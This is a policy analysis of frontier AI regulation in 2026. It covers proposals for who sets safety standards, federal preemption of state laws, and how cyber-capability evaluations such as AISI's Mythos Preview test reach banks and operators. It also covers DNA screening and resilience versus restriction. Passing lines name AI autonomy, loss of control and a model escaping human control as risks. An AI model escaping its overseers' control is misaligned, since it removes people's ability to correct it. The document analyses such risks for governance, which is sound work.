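Developers know more about their own models than officials do, but a good standard also depends on knowledge that developers lack. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June, acknowledges that no company can replicate the US government's classified intelligence or its expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence. For example, a developer may know how often its model can write a working exploit but still need an intelligence agency to tell it which groups are looking for one.

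In its blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that developers supply evidence about what works and the regulator write the standard. If one company demonstrated a stronger protection, the regulator could require it of the others in the next review. This answers most of the argument that companies should write the baseline because they have the best information, provided that they also have to hand over unfavourable evidence.

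Speed is a more serious problem for regulators. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to issue minimum requirements for company frameworks, and would require a review at least once a year. Anthropic revised its own policy four times in four months. If the effective scale of training grew ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, by the next annual review the requirements would apply to models with nine times the effective scale of those their drafters had studied.

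How much the delay matters depends on what the standard specifies. A rule that names a particular benchmark may be obsolete within months, but one that requires developers to test for attacks on well-defended networks, and to declare the number of attempts and the token budget in advance, should last much longer. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but it only weakly supports leaving the whole standard to companies.

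Trahan's office proposes to gain speed by relying on private verifiers, which its Q&A on an earlier draft describes as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). They may be more agile, but ARI observes that no healthy market for such verifiers exists yet.

The federal government's lack of expertise is also a constraint. OpenAI would require federal tests only once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with developers, has enough staff and equipment. An earlier draft of the federal legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. But this lack of expertise is partly a result of policy, because an agency with no duty to test models has a weak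 case for funding to test them. Britain's AI Security Institute runs some of the most informative hacking tests, which shows that a government body can acquire the skills. Deciding how much risk the public should accept is a separate task, in which AI companies have no special expertise.

The worry about small firms is mostly about a law's thresholds. SB 53 requires a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require one from a frontier developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. ARI would ignore revenue and cover any company that had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent $100 million on training in the past year. None of these rules would affect an ordinary software start-up. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of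 the FRONTIER Act, says in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill targets only a handful of companies.

### Security rules in nuclear, chemical and health care firms

Other industries have faced the same choice. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares seven American regimes that make firms adopt security standards, in industries such as nuclear, chemicals and health care. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. The report covers how to get developers to protect their models and systems from theft, misuse and tampering, which is only one part of AI safety.

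Federal agencies or industry consortia set up each regime because they believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Mitch and colleagues identify four elements that a regime needs: an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it; requirements that define what firms must protect and how; a way to verify compliance, such as audits; and a way to enforce it, such as penalties or the loss of a benefit. Where one of these was underdeveloped or badly run, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common.

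By this measure, SB 53 is incomplete. It provides for penalties, but it does not specify how well a developer must protect a model, and it does not let the state test models. A detailed state standard would not be enough either if the state had nobody competent to check compliance.

Mitch and colleagues then designed three possible regimes for AI developers and compared them with a fourth option, self-regulation with government help. Their ratings are as follows.

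| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | Low |
| Standards for developers that want to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with public–private collaboration | Low | Low | High |

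The pattern supports a government standard if the danger is great enough to justify the cost. Mitch and colleagues similarly conclude that those who expect catastrophic harm have reason to choose strict government rules, while those with a more moderate view of the risk may prefer a lighter arrangement. They also see reason to involve industry even in a government regime, because firms know which requirements would be impractical and may follow a standard more sincerely if they help write it.

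This evidence is useful for designing a regime, but it doesn't show how much harm a regime prevents. The ratings are judgements about arrangements that nobody has tried on AI developers, and case studies of existing regimes cannot show what the same industries would have done without them. Compliance is also an imperfect measure, because a company can install every control on a list and still have its model stolen through a weakness the list omits. Mitch and colleagues propose a government standard that would combine prescribed controls with required outcomes, and its inspectors would include government teams that try to break in.

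### Graded duties, outcome standards and expiry dates

Supporters of a mandated baseline can reduce its drawbacks by making duties heavier for some developers than for others, specifying results instead of methods, or letting the law expire unless legislators renew it.

The FRONTIER Act would place heavier duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also write a framework, comply with it and pay for an annual compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would judge at least twice a year both whether they had kept their promises and whether their protections were adequate.

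The bill uses size as a rough guide to danger and makes that guide difficult to correct. The Commerce official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If cheaper training methods allowed smaller companies to build equally dangerous models, only Congress could extend the duties to them. Under ARI's proposal, the regulator would instead review the computing threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

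An outcome standard leaves the method to the developer, so it should stay useful longer than a list of controls. The FRONTIER Act sets one for the largest developers, whose protections must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

This test could allow a great deal of avoidable risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is

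0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

so the model passes. It would still pass if the developer had refused to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would have halved the risk and so prevented $50 billion of expected harm. A better standard would ask whether each further safeguard is worth its cost, as well as whether the model is beneficial overall. The Commerce official might be able to add such a requirement through the minimum rules for frameworks, but the definition itself does not demand it.

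Outcome standards also depend on measurement. If a rule allows at most 1 in 1,000 attempts to get past a safeguard, a tester would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a single success to be 95% confident that the safeguard met it. Real attackers learn from their failures and share what works, so their attempts would not be independent. For rare disasters, a regulator will have to combine an outcome standard with requirements for how the developer tests and what evidence it keeps.

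Expiry dates make legislators reconsider a rule whose drafters could not predict how the technology would develop. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let its auditing duties and its limits on state law lapse after three years. ARI's regime would last nine years, with reviews of each part before the end.

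A three-year sunset is probably too short. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier once the government had licensed one with room for a client. If licensing took a year, the duty to hire would begin two years after enactment. If the law expired after three years, Congress would have to decide on renewal with about a year of results. Companies could also delay expensive investments in the hope that the duty would lapse.

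ARI adds a rule that the public's margin of safety can never fall from one review to the next. This would stop a regulator from yielding to industry pressure, but it could also keep a mistaken requirement in place. For example, Anthropic abandoned its original three-month testing interval because it led to rushed tests. Under ARI's rule, a regulator could make such a change only by proving that less frequent testing was at least as safe. Capability evaluations are so uncertain that this could be hard to prove even if it were true.

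The arguments favour a narrow state minimum with company frameworks above it. The state could specify which dangers developers must test for, how much evidence they need to rule out a capability, and which protections they must provide after a few clear test results. Developers could design the rest of their frameworks and exceed the minimum. A standard of evidence would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and regulators could write one without knowing the model as well as OpenAI did.

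### Who would set the standard under the current proposals

At the start of December 2026, the proposals under consideration differed more in how they treated test results than in which subjects they covered.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Role of evaluation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | The state | Licensed verifiers test models against state standards throughout development and use | Published in November; needs legislation |
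| Australia's announcement | The government, through the Australian AI Standards | Companies must allow independent evaluation | Announced on 10 November without a draft law |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | A federal official sets minimum requirements for frameworks; companies choose their risk thresholds | Companies assess their models; verifiers judge whether the largest developers' protections are adequate | Introduced in the House, not enacted |
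| FRONTIER Act, reported rewrite | No reported change | Adds audits and disclosure for AI that helps build AI | In preparation |
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator, with a minimum that can only become more protective | Government teams test models and examine developers | Proposal from an advocacy group |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress, building on the three state laws | CAISI tests the most capable models before release and recommends protections | Proposal from a developer |

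California's report would stop developers from choosing their own minimum safety standards. Its central recommendation, according to Random Lengths News, is that the state set the standards, "not companies themselves", with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more capable AI. Licensed private verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, which would give them considerable influence over what the standards meant in practice. If the state required protection against "serious" hacking ability, a verifier might decide whether that meant 3 or 9 successful attacks in 10. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

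Australia's government has chosen a new regulator, with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute, but has not settled how to decide which companies to cover. The duty to respond to updated standards suggests that officials intend to control what the standards contain. All six announced duties match recommendations that a parliamentary committee made in a letter of 12 October. Piper Alderman says the scope of independent evaluation is still an open question, including how much access evaluators would get to confidential models. If the law only required companies to permit a test, the result might have no effect.

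The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements must address how developers identify their risk thresholds. Depending on how ambitious the responsible official is, the rules could make strict demands about thresholds or only require companies to explain their choices. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available, so it covers some attacks that a criminal supervises, which the state laws seem to omit.

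ARI proposes that frameworks cover five kinds of risk: biological, chemical and other weapons; hacking; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, including loss of control. For each, the developer would have to justify its tests and state which results would lead it to act. Government teams would test models against both the developer's thresholds and the federal minimum. Examiners would also study the developer's practices, much as Federal Reserve staff supervise the largest banks. ARI wants both checks because government teams can find through testing that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, and examiners can find that the developer never ran the test.

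OpenAI's blueprint gives evaluation a prominent role but little direct force. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards before release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline would protect companies from open-ended delay, but it would also let Congress severely weaken the testing system by underfunding it.

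The developer in the earlier example restricts only models that succeed in 9 of 10 simulated attacks, and its new model succeeds in 6. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could publicly recommend restrictions, but the developer could decline them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could find a very large developer's threshold inadequate and recommend a correction, but the developer would still decide on release unless the government used its emergency powers. Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator could reject the threshold as below the federal minimum, and development or release would stop while the regulator and the developer disputed whether the protections were adequate. California's recommendations would make the developer meet a state standard, though nobody can yet tell whether 6 successes would breach it.

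ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* questions whether developers with a strong incentive to release risky models should make the initial decision, and calls for serious debate about it. The concern is reasonable for models that have already produced an alarming result. But if the government had to approve every release, it would need far more testing capacity than CAISI has, and staff shortages would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

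Companies may face government restrictions even without a written standard. ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria, although the June 2026 executive order made federal testing voluntary. If ARI is right, a published baseline would also protect developers, who could read the rules in advance and challenge a decision that departed from them.

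### A federal minimum or a federal replacement?

Congress also has to decide what happens to the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It could set a federal minimum and let states demand more, or it could override (“preempt”) state rules on the same subject, including stricter ones.

Congress has repeatedly declined to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In December 2025, an executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. By June, that effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

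Obernolte and Trahan then tried a narrower approach in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft they released on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed it. The Democrats who chair a House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue.

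The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on fewer subjects, but with no expiry date. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary is ambiguous about whether existing laws would survive. The word "new" suggests they would, and Policy Gradients, which supports the bill, also describes it as taking precedence over new state laws. But the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets.

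Supporters of replacing state laws with a federal law want developers to face one set of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would leave the country behind China. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common parts of the state laws, add federal testing, and then preempt state rules on the same risks. There is also a democratic argument that a strict California rule could in effect bind Texans, who had no vote on it, because developers rarely build a separate model for each state.

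The patchwork of state laws is not yet much of a burden in this field. The three laws share most of their definitions, and OpenAI itself calls them harmonised. Most differences would not create conflicts, since a developer can satisfy several minimum standards by meeting the strictest. Conflicts could arise if states required incompatible tests or separate audits of the same framework. California's recommendations make such differences more likely, so replacing state laws would matter most where a state had decided that the common standard was too weak.

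Opponents see the states as a safeguard against inaction in Congress. ARI's president, Brad Carson, argues that state lawmakers have protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. He also objects that the FRONTIER Act would preempt state efforts immediately, although the private verification meant to replace them would take years to establish. Even if the government licensed a suitable verifier within a year, the largest developers could wait another year to hire one, and states could not fill the gap with new verification rules.

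Trahan's office responds that state attorneys general could receive companies' confidential reports and help enforce the federal standard, so a passive administration in Washington could not prevent enforcement by itself. This is a valuable protection against weak enforcement, but it would not fix a weak standard. If the federal minimum let a developer choose a threshold of 9 successful attacks in 10, California's attorney general could only hold the developer to that threshold.

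Trahan now seems to be moving towards a federal minimum. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that she was rewriting the bill to preempt only less stringent state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might proceed without him. In September he had hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control Congress from January. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

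If a federal rule preserves stricter state laws, somebody has to decide which laws are stricter. Suppose federal law restricts any model that succeeds in 5 of 10 simulated attacks using up to 100 million tokens, while a state restricts any that succeeds in 3 of 10 using up to 10 million. The state's threshold is lower, but the federal test allows more tokens and might reveal an ability that the state's test misses. ARI would let compliance with federal law satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective, so a court or regulator would still have to make this comparison. Congress could avoid that problem by having federal law replace state laws entirely, but only once federal verification was running. Developers would eventually get a single standard, and states could keep legislating in the meantime.

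## Do evaluation results reach the organisations that must withstand AI-enabled harm?

Even when standards apply to developers, repairing a hospital's software or checking a DNA supplier's orders falls to organisations that did not build the AI model and usually cannot test it. They depend on others to tell them what it can do. In April 2026, British ministers passed an evaluation result for an Anthropic model on to business leaders, about a week after the company announced the model. By July, the European Central Bank (ECB) had given large banks a deadline for planning their response. No law required ministers or the ECB to act on the result, and most of what officials published between April and July imposed no new duties.

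### How long is the buffer?

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments cannot keep a dangerous capability away from criminals indefinitely, because it gets cheaper to reproduce over time. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

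Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a capability spreads, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She counts the buffer from the point when people can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any model has it. Governments can therefore lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting earlier.

Some early forecasts are false alarms. Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's report that its models were on the cusp of this. The laboratory trial with 153 novices later found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. Such an uncertain forecast can still justify stockpiling protective equipment, which would also help in a natural outbreak, but it is a weaker reason for a costly measure that helps only if the forecast is right.

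In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about 4 months for open models, which anyone can download. In July, AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks for two leading open models. Ropes & Gray (2026) mention a possible lag of only about two months, based on a Chinese open model released in June that reportedly matched Claude Mythos Preview at finding software flaws. This second-hand claim about one ability is weak evidence that the average lag has fallen, but the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the lag as narrowing.

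Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the defence:

spare time = lag + advance warning − delay in telling defenders − time they need

Suppose open models trail closed models by 6 months, evaluators predict a capability 2 months before closed models reach it, and the warning takes 1 month to reach a hospital. The hospital then has 7 months to prepare before open models have the capability. If it needs 3 months to introduce multi-factor authentication, it finishes with 4 months to spare. If it needs 12 months to replace computers that no longer receive security updates, it is exposed for 5 months.

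Periodic tests can easily miss buffers this short. Under DORA, the EU's financial resilience law, financial firms chosen by their supervisors must undergo an advanced test, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems, at least every three years. If a new hacking ability appears at a random point in a three-year cycle, the chance that a test falls within the buffer is 4/36, or 11%, for a 4-month buffer and 19% for a 7-month buffer. Yearly tests would raise these figures to 33% and 58%.

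An earlier test can still reveal weaknesses that a later model would exploit, and DORA also requires systems that support critical functions to undergo simpler tests at least once a year. But attackers' capabilities are changing quickly. British ministers cited an AISI assessment that frontier capabilities were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months before, while Linklaters (2026) give AISI's doubling time for hacking as 4.7 months. Over three years, the measure would grow by a factor of 512 if it doubled every 4 months and about 23 if it doubled every 8, though extrapolating that far is unreliable.

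The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities in the EU, warn in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) that annual penetration tests may be insufficient. They suggest moving towards continuous monitoring where possible.

Defenders also have less time to deal with each flaw. According to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. A criminal with a capable model might need only minutes or hours to turn the same flaw into an attack. Banks normally test a patch before installing it, so many urgent patches at once would force them to choose between leaving flaws open and risking an outage. The choice is harder for plants, ports and pipelines. The Australian law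 firm Gilbert + Tobin points out that some industrial systems cannot be patched safely without a planned shutdown or a safety review.

The adaptation buffer is therefore most useful for work that makes later emergencies easier to handle, such as separating networks, listing all software in use and deciding who may shut a system down.

### From Mythos Preview to a bank's action plan

AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a test result reaching organisations at risk. In *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told British business leaders on 15 April 2026 that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable" at cyber attacks than any it had assessed before. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, obtain the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security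 Centre (NCSC).

The letter advised companies to take the same steps the government recommends against ordinary attacks. The evaluation made this advice more urgent but did not change its content. This was reasonable, since most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as old software and missing backups. The advice was not binding, so a company that ignored the letter broke no new rule.

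Six days later, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) connected the evaluation to a legal duty. Natalie Black, writing on behalf of Ofcom, the communications regulator, cited AISI's results and told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier models and act on them "in line with your security duties". She expected measures consistent with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, and said Ofcom would contact operators to review their progress. The law had not changed, but operators now knew that their regulator expected them to take this threat into account.

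Black's letter described the model as "incrementally" more capable at exploiting flaws, whereas the ministers' letter had said "substantially". Both words fit AISI's results, because Mythos Preview completed somewhat more steps on average than the next best model but was the first to finish the simulated attack. A board that received both letters could reasonably have been unsure how worried to be. Neither letter mentioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, the caveat an operator would most need to judge whether its own defences would hold.

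In a joint statement on 15 May, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked financial firms to fix flaws faster and in larger numbers, manage risks from suppliers and open-source software, and consider automated defences and insurance. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had said in April that he saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

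The FCA and its partners said in a footnote that they did not intend their statement to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) agrees that the statement creates no new requirements, but says it clearly signals how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. A bank that ignored the statement and then suffered an attack would therefore find it harder to argue that its precautions had been adequate. New York's financial regulator sent similar letters. Ropes & Gray says these impose no new requirements but are likely to matter when examiners visit.

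European authorities acted later and required more. The ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) reports that its board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, the ECB's supervisory chair, Claudia Buch (2026), then ordered the action plans due on 31 October. Banks had to assign responsibilities, funding and dates to each measure, and address areas including exposed equipment, patching, outdated systems and crisis management.

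Buch also postponed an annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting other supervisory work. This was sensible, because the staff who would fill in the questionnaire may also be needed to repair the systems. The ECB planned to compare the submitted plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it changed for its recipients |
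|---|---|---|
| 15 April | UK ministers' letter to business leaders | Nothing legally; it was advice |
| 21 April | Ofcom's letter to operators of essential services | A stricter reading of existing security duties |
| 15 May | UK joint statement to financial firms | A stricter reading in practice, though officially no new expectations |
| 25 June | ESRB warning, published on 7 July | Nothing directly; it told authorities to take the risk into account |
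| 7 July | ECB letter to large banks | A new task with a deadline, based on DORA |
| 31 July | European Supervisory Authorities' statement | Guidance, with an annex of examples that adds no requirements |

Only large euro-area banks received a specific new task. In *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, A&O Shearman expected national supervisors to make similar demands of smaller banks.

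The timing was tight even for the large banks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put a comparable open model between early August and early November. The banks' plans were due at the end of October, and many of the measures in them would take longer to carry out. If the report about the Chinese model is right, anyone could download a tool about as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws before the ECB sent its letter. Buch told banks to fix known weaknesses without delay, and that instruction probably did more for security during the lag than the plans did.

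A plan written for one model also becomes outdated. Linklaters expects each new generation of models to find flaws that the last one missed, which would leave the previous round of defensive testing incomplete.

### Does any binding law name AI capability as a trigger?

Four legal regimes could require organisations at risk to act on an evaluation result. Each is worded broadly enough to cover AI-assisted attacks, but none sets a level of AI capability at which new duties apply.

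| Regime and status | Who it covers | Where an evaluation result could matter |
|---|---|---|
| DORA (in force) | EU financial firms | Risk management and recovery, and supervisors' power to ask for more frequent attack tests |
| NIS2 (an EU directive that member states apply through national law) | Organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, water and some manufacturing | Security measures must be proportionate and take account of the state of the art |
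| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (still in Parliament on 15 April 2026) | Would extend existing rules for essential services, for example to data centres | Ministers could direct organisations to act against threats to national security |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (in force) | Entities responsible for critical infrastructure | A written programme must identify and manage material cyber and supply-chain risks |

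The mid-sized manufacturer with vulnerable software might therefore have a duty to act. If it belongs to a manufacturing sector covered by NIS2, it must keep its security in line with the state of the art, and a public evaluation is evidence of the current state of the art in attacks. Gilbert + Tobin similarly argue that Mythos raises the standard expected under existing Australian law without creating a new legal regime. They include workplace safety law, since an attack on industrial equipment can injure people.

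There are good reasons to write these laws without reference to AI. The European Supervisory Authorities describe the EU framework as "technology-neutral", and a hospital needs working backups whether its attacker is a person or a model. But this also means that nobody has to respond to any particular evaluation result. Ofcom chose to write to its operators within two weeks of the announcement, but a regulator could have waited a year without breaking any rule.

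The ESRB's warning defines a frontier model as one that can materially affect offensive or defensive cyber operations. This shows that officials can define models by what they do, although the warning is not binding. Such a definition can work for a bank supervisor because it is responding to a model that already exists, whereas a developer planning a training run needs to know in advance whether a rule will cover its model.

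One way to connect the two would be to keep the duties neutral but require the supervisor to decide whether to act on evaluation results. For example, if a public evaluator reported that a model could take over a defended corporate network, the supervisor could have 30 days to decide whether to shorten deadlines or testing intervals and to publish its reasons. DORA already lets supervisors change how often a firm undergoes attack tests, so the rule would require them to consider using a power they already have. It would also make the supervisor consider the caveats that the British letters left out.

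Organisations may also know what a model can do without being able to use it for defence. Companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could search their own software with Mythos Preview, while others had to wait for the resulting fixes. The European Commission complains that developers outside the EU decide who gets such access and often do not explain their criteria. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* adds that temporary American export controls made European governments more anxious about access.

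The Commission promised guidance on access by the end of 2026 and support for a European evaluation capacity in 2027, but the guidance will not oblige developers to give anyone access. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that the Commission's plan came with no new legislation. Banks also depend on software makers to write the patches they install. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to handle flaws throughout a product's life, but it does not fully apply until December 2027.

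### DNA synthesis screening

In biology, the comparable choke point is the companies that make DNA to order, because someone who wants to build a virus from a published genetic sequence will usually need to buy some of the DNA. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

Many suppliers screen voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, screen orders and customers, and the group has said they account for about 80% of the world's capacity. Screening may stop a smaller share of dangerous orders, because an informed attacker would look for a supplier in the other 20%. The main benefit of a compulsory rule would be to stop attackers from avoiding screening this way.

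Governments have mostly relied on guidance and funding conditions. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to an American framework in April 2024 under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its Biotech Act of December 2025, and American senators introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in early 2026 to require it by law. Neither proposal made a supplier's duties depend on an evaluation of an AI model.

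Tests of screening have given mixed results. Researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. The researchers used simple tricks and no advanced AI, which means much of the weakness was unrelated to new models.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested whether screening programs could detect dangerous proteins that had been redesigned with AI to have different sequences but similar predicted structures. Some programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After their makers updated them, the programs caught on average 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers relied on computer predictions and did not make the proteins, so they could not tell how dangerous the remaining 3% would be.

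The second study is a rare example of an evaluation that reached defenders in time. Although no law required it, Wittmann and colleagues shared the weakness confidentially with suppliers and software makers, who could repair it before publication. This worked because only a few screening programs needed updating, whereas a flaw in a widely used operating system may affect millions of organisations that each have to install the patch.

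### Measuring how prepared a country or a company is

A regulator that learns of a new capability still needs to know who is least able to cope with it. Gandhi and colleagues designed the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* to assess this for countries.

The framework sorts measurable indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as a country's dependence on digital services or the health of its population. Coping capacity covers the immediate response, including emergency services, medical stockpiles and how quickly organisations install patches. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security staff and screening DNA orders. Assessors could combine statistics with questionnaires for officials and experts.

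So far, the researchers have tried it only on Australia. Using public data, they identified several possible improvements, including larger health stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and better cybersecurity practice across government. They did not calculate a score, and they could not say whether Australia was well prepared, because they had no agreed level of adequate resilience and no other countries to compare. Many of their sources were rankings, which show that one country is ahead of another but not whether either is safe. They found a useful index for health security but no cybersecurity index with enough detail, and much of the data was old.

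In August 2026, Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. They ask how a company's decisions change a society's resilience, which Gandhi and colleagues treat as the background to those decisions. For example, a company adds to adaptive capacity when it restricts risky uses, searches aggressively for failures and publishes what it learns from them.

They applied their indicators to Microsoft's public documents as an illustration. Such documents can show that a company offers a monitoring tool, but not how many customers switch it on or whether it catches failures in time. Neither trial tested whether a better rating is associated with less harm. Until someone compares ratings with outcomes in real incidents, the framework is more useful as a checklist for finding gaps than as a basis for legal duties.

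### Resilience or restriction?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against restricting AI models, which might otherwise be the better option for governments if buffers are short and most defenders are slow. Nuclear controls could work because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To stop a capability from spreading, a government would have to control open models, limit access to commercial ones and tighten both restrictions as training became cheaper, and one technical advance could still defeat the whole system.

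They argue that resilience spreads the defences across many organisations and works whatever the source of the attack. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether the criminal used a foreign model, a stolen model or no model at all. They also point to automated tools for finding software flaws, some of which have outperformed people for years. Developers released these tools openly, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems.

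That precedent is less reassuring than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. The older tools find flaws, but models such as Mythos Preview can also build attacks and carry out many of the steps unaided. The ESRB expects attackers to benefit more in the short to medium term, because they do not have to test patches, keep payment systems running or comply with regulations. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a difficult transition. They recall that teenagers once took down major websites, and they accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

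The short gap before open models catch up weakens the case for permanent restrictions but makes a brief delay more valuable. If open models trail by 4 months, delaying a release by 3 months gives defenders 75% more time. The delay helps only if it postpones wide access, which it would not if a rival released a similar model the next week. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluation before release could give defenders useful time, and object mainly to restrictions with no clear limit. Toner also favours delaying wide release while defenders prepare. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted the model and used the time to help selected companies repair their software.

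Toner also limits the case against restriction to misuse by people, because societies have long experience of adapting to new weapons in criminal hands. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against a model that escaped human control, and she doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

Somebody also has to pay for resilience measures such as a school's security. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but they admit that the American government has invested too little, and they blame a political system in which too many people can block action. Even if it would be better in principle, a policy that depends on many agencies working well together is a risky substitute for one that a few companies could carry out.

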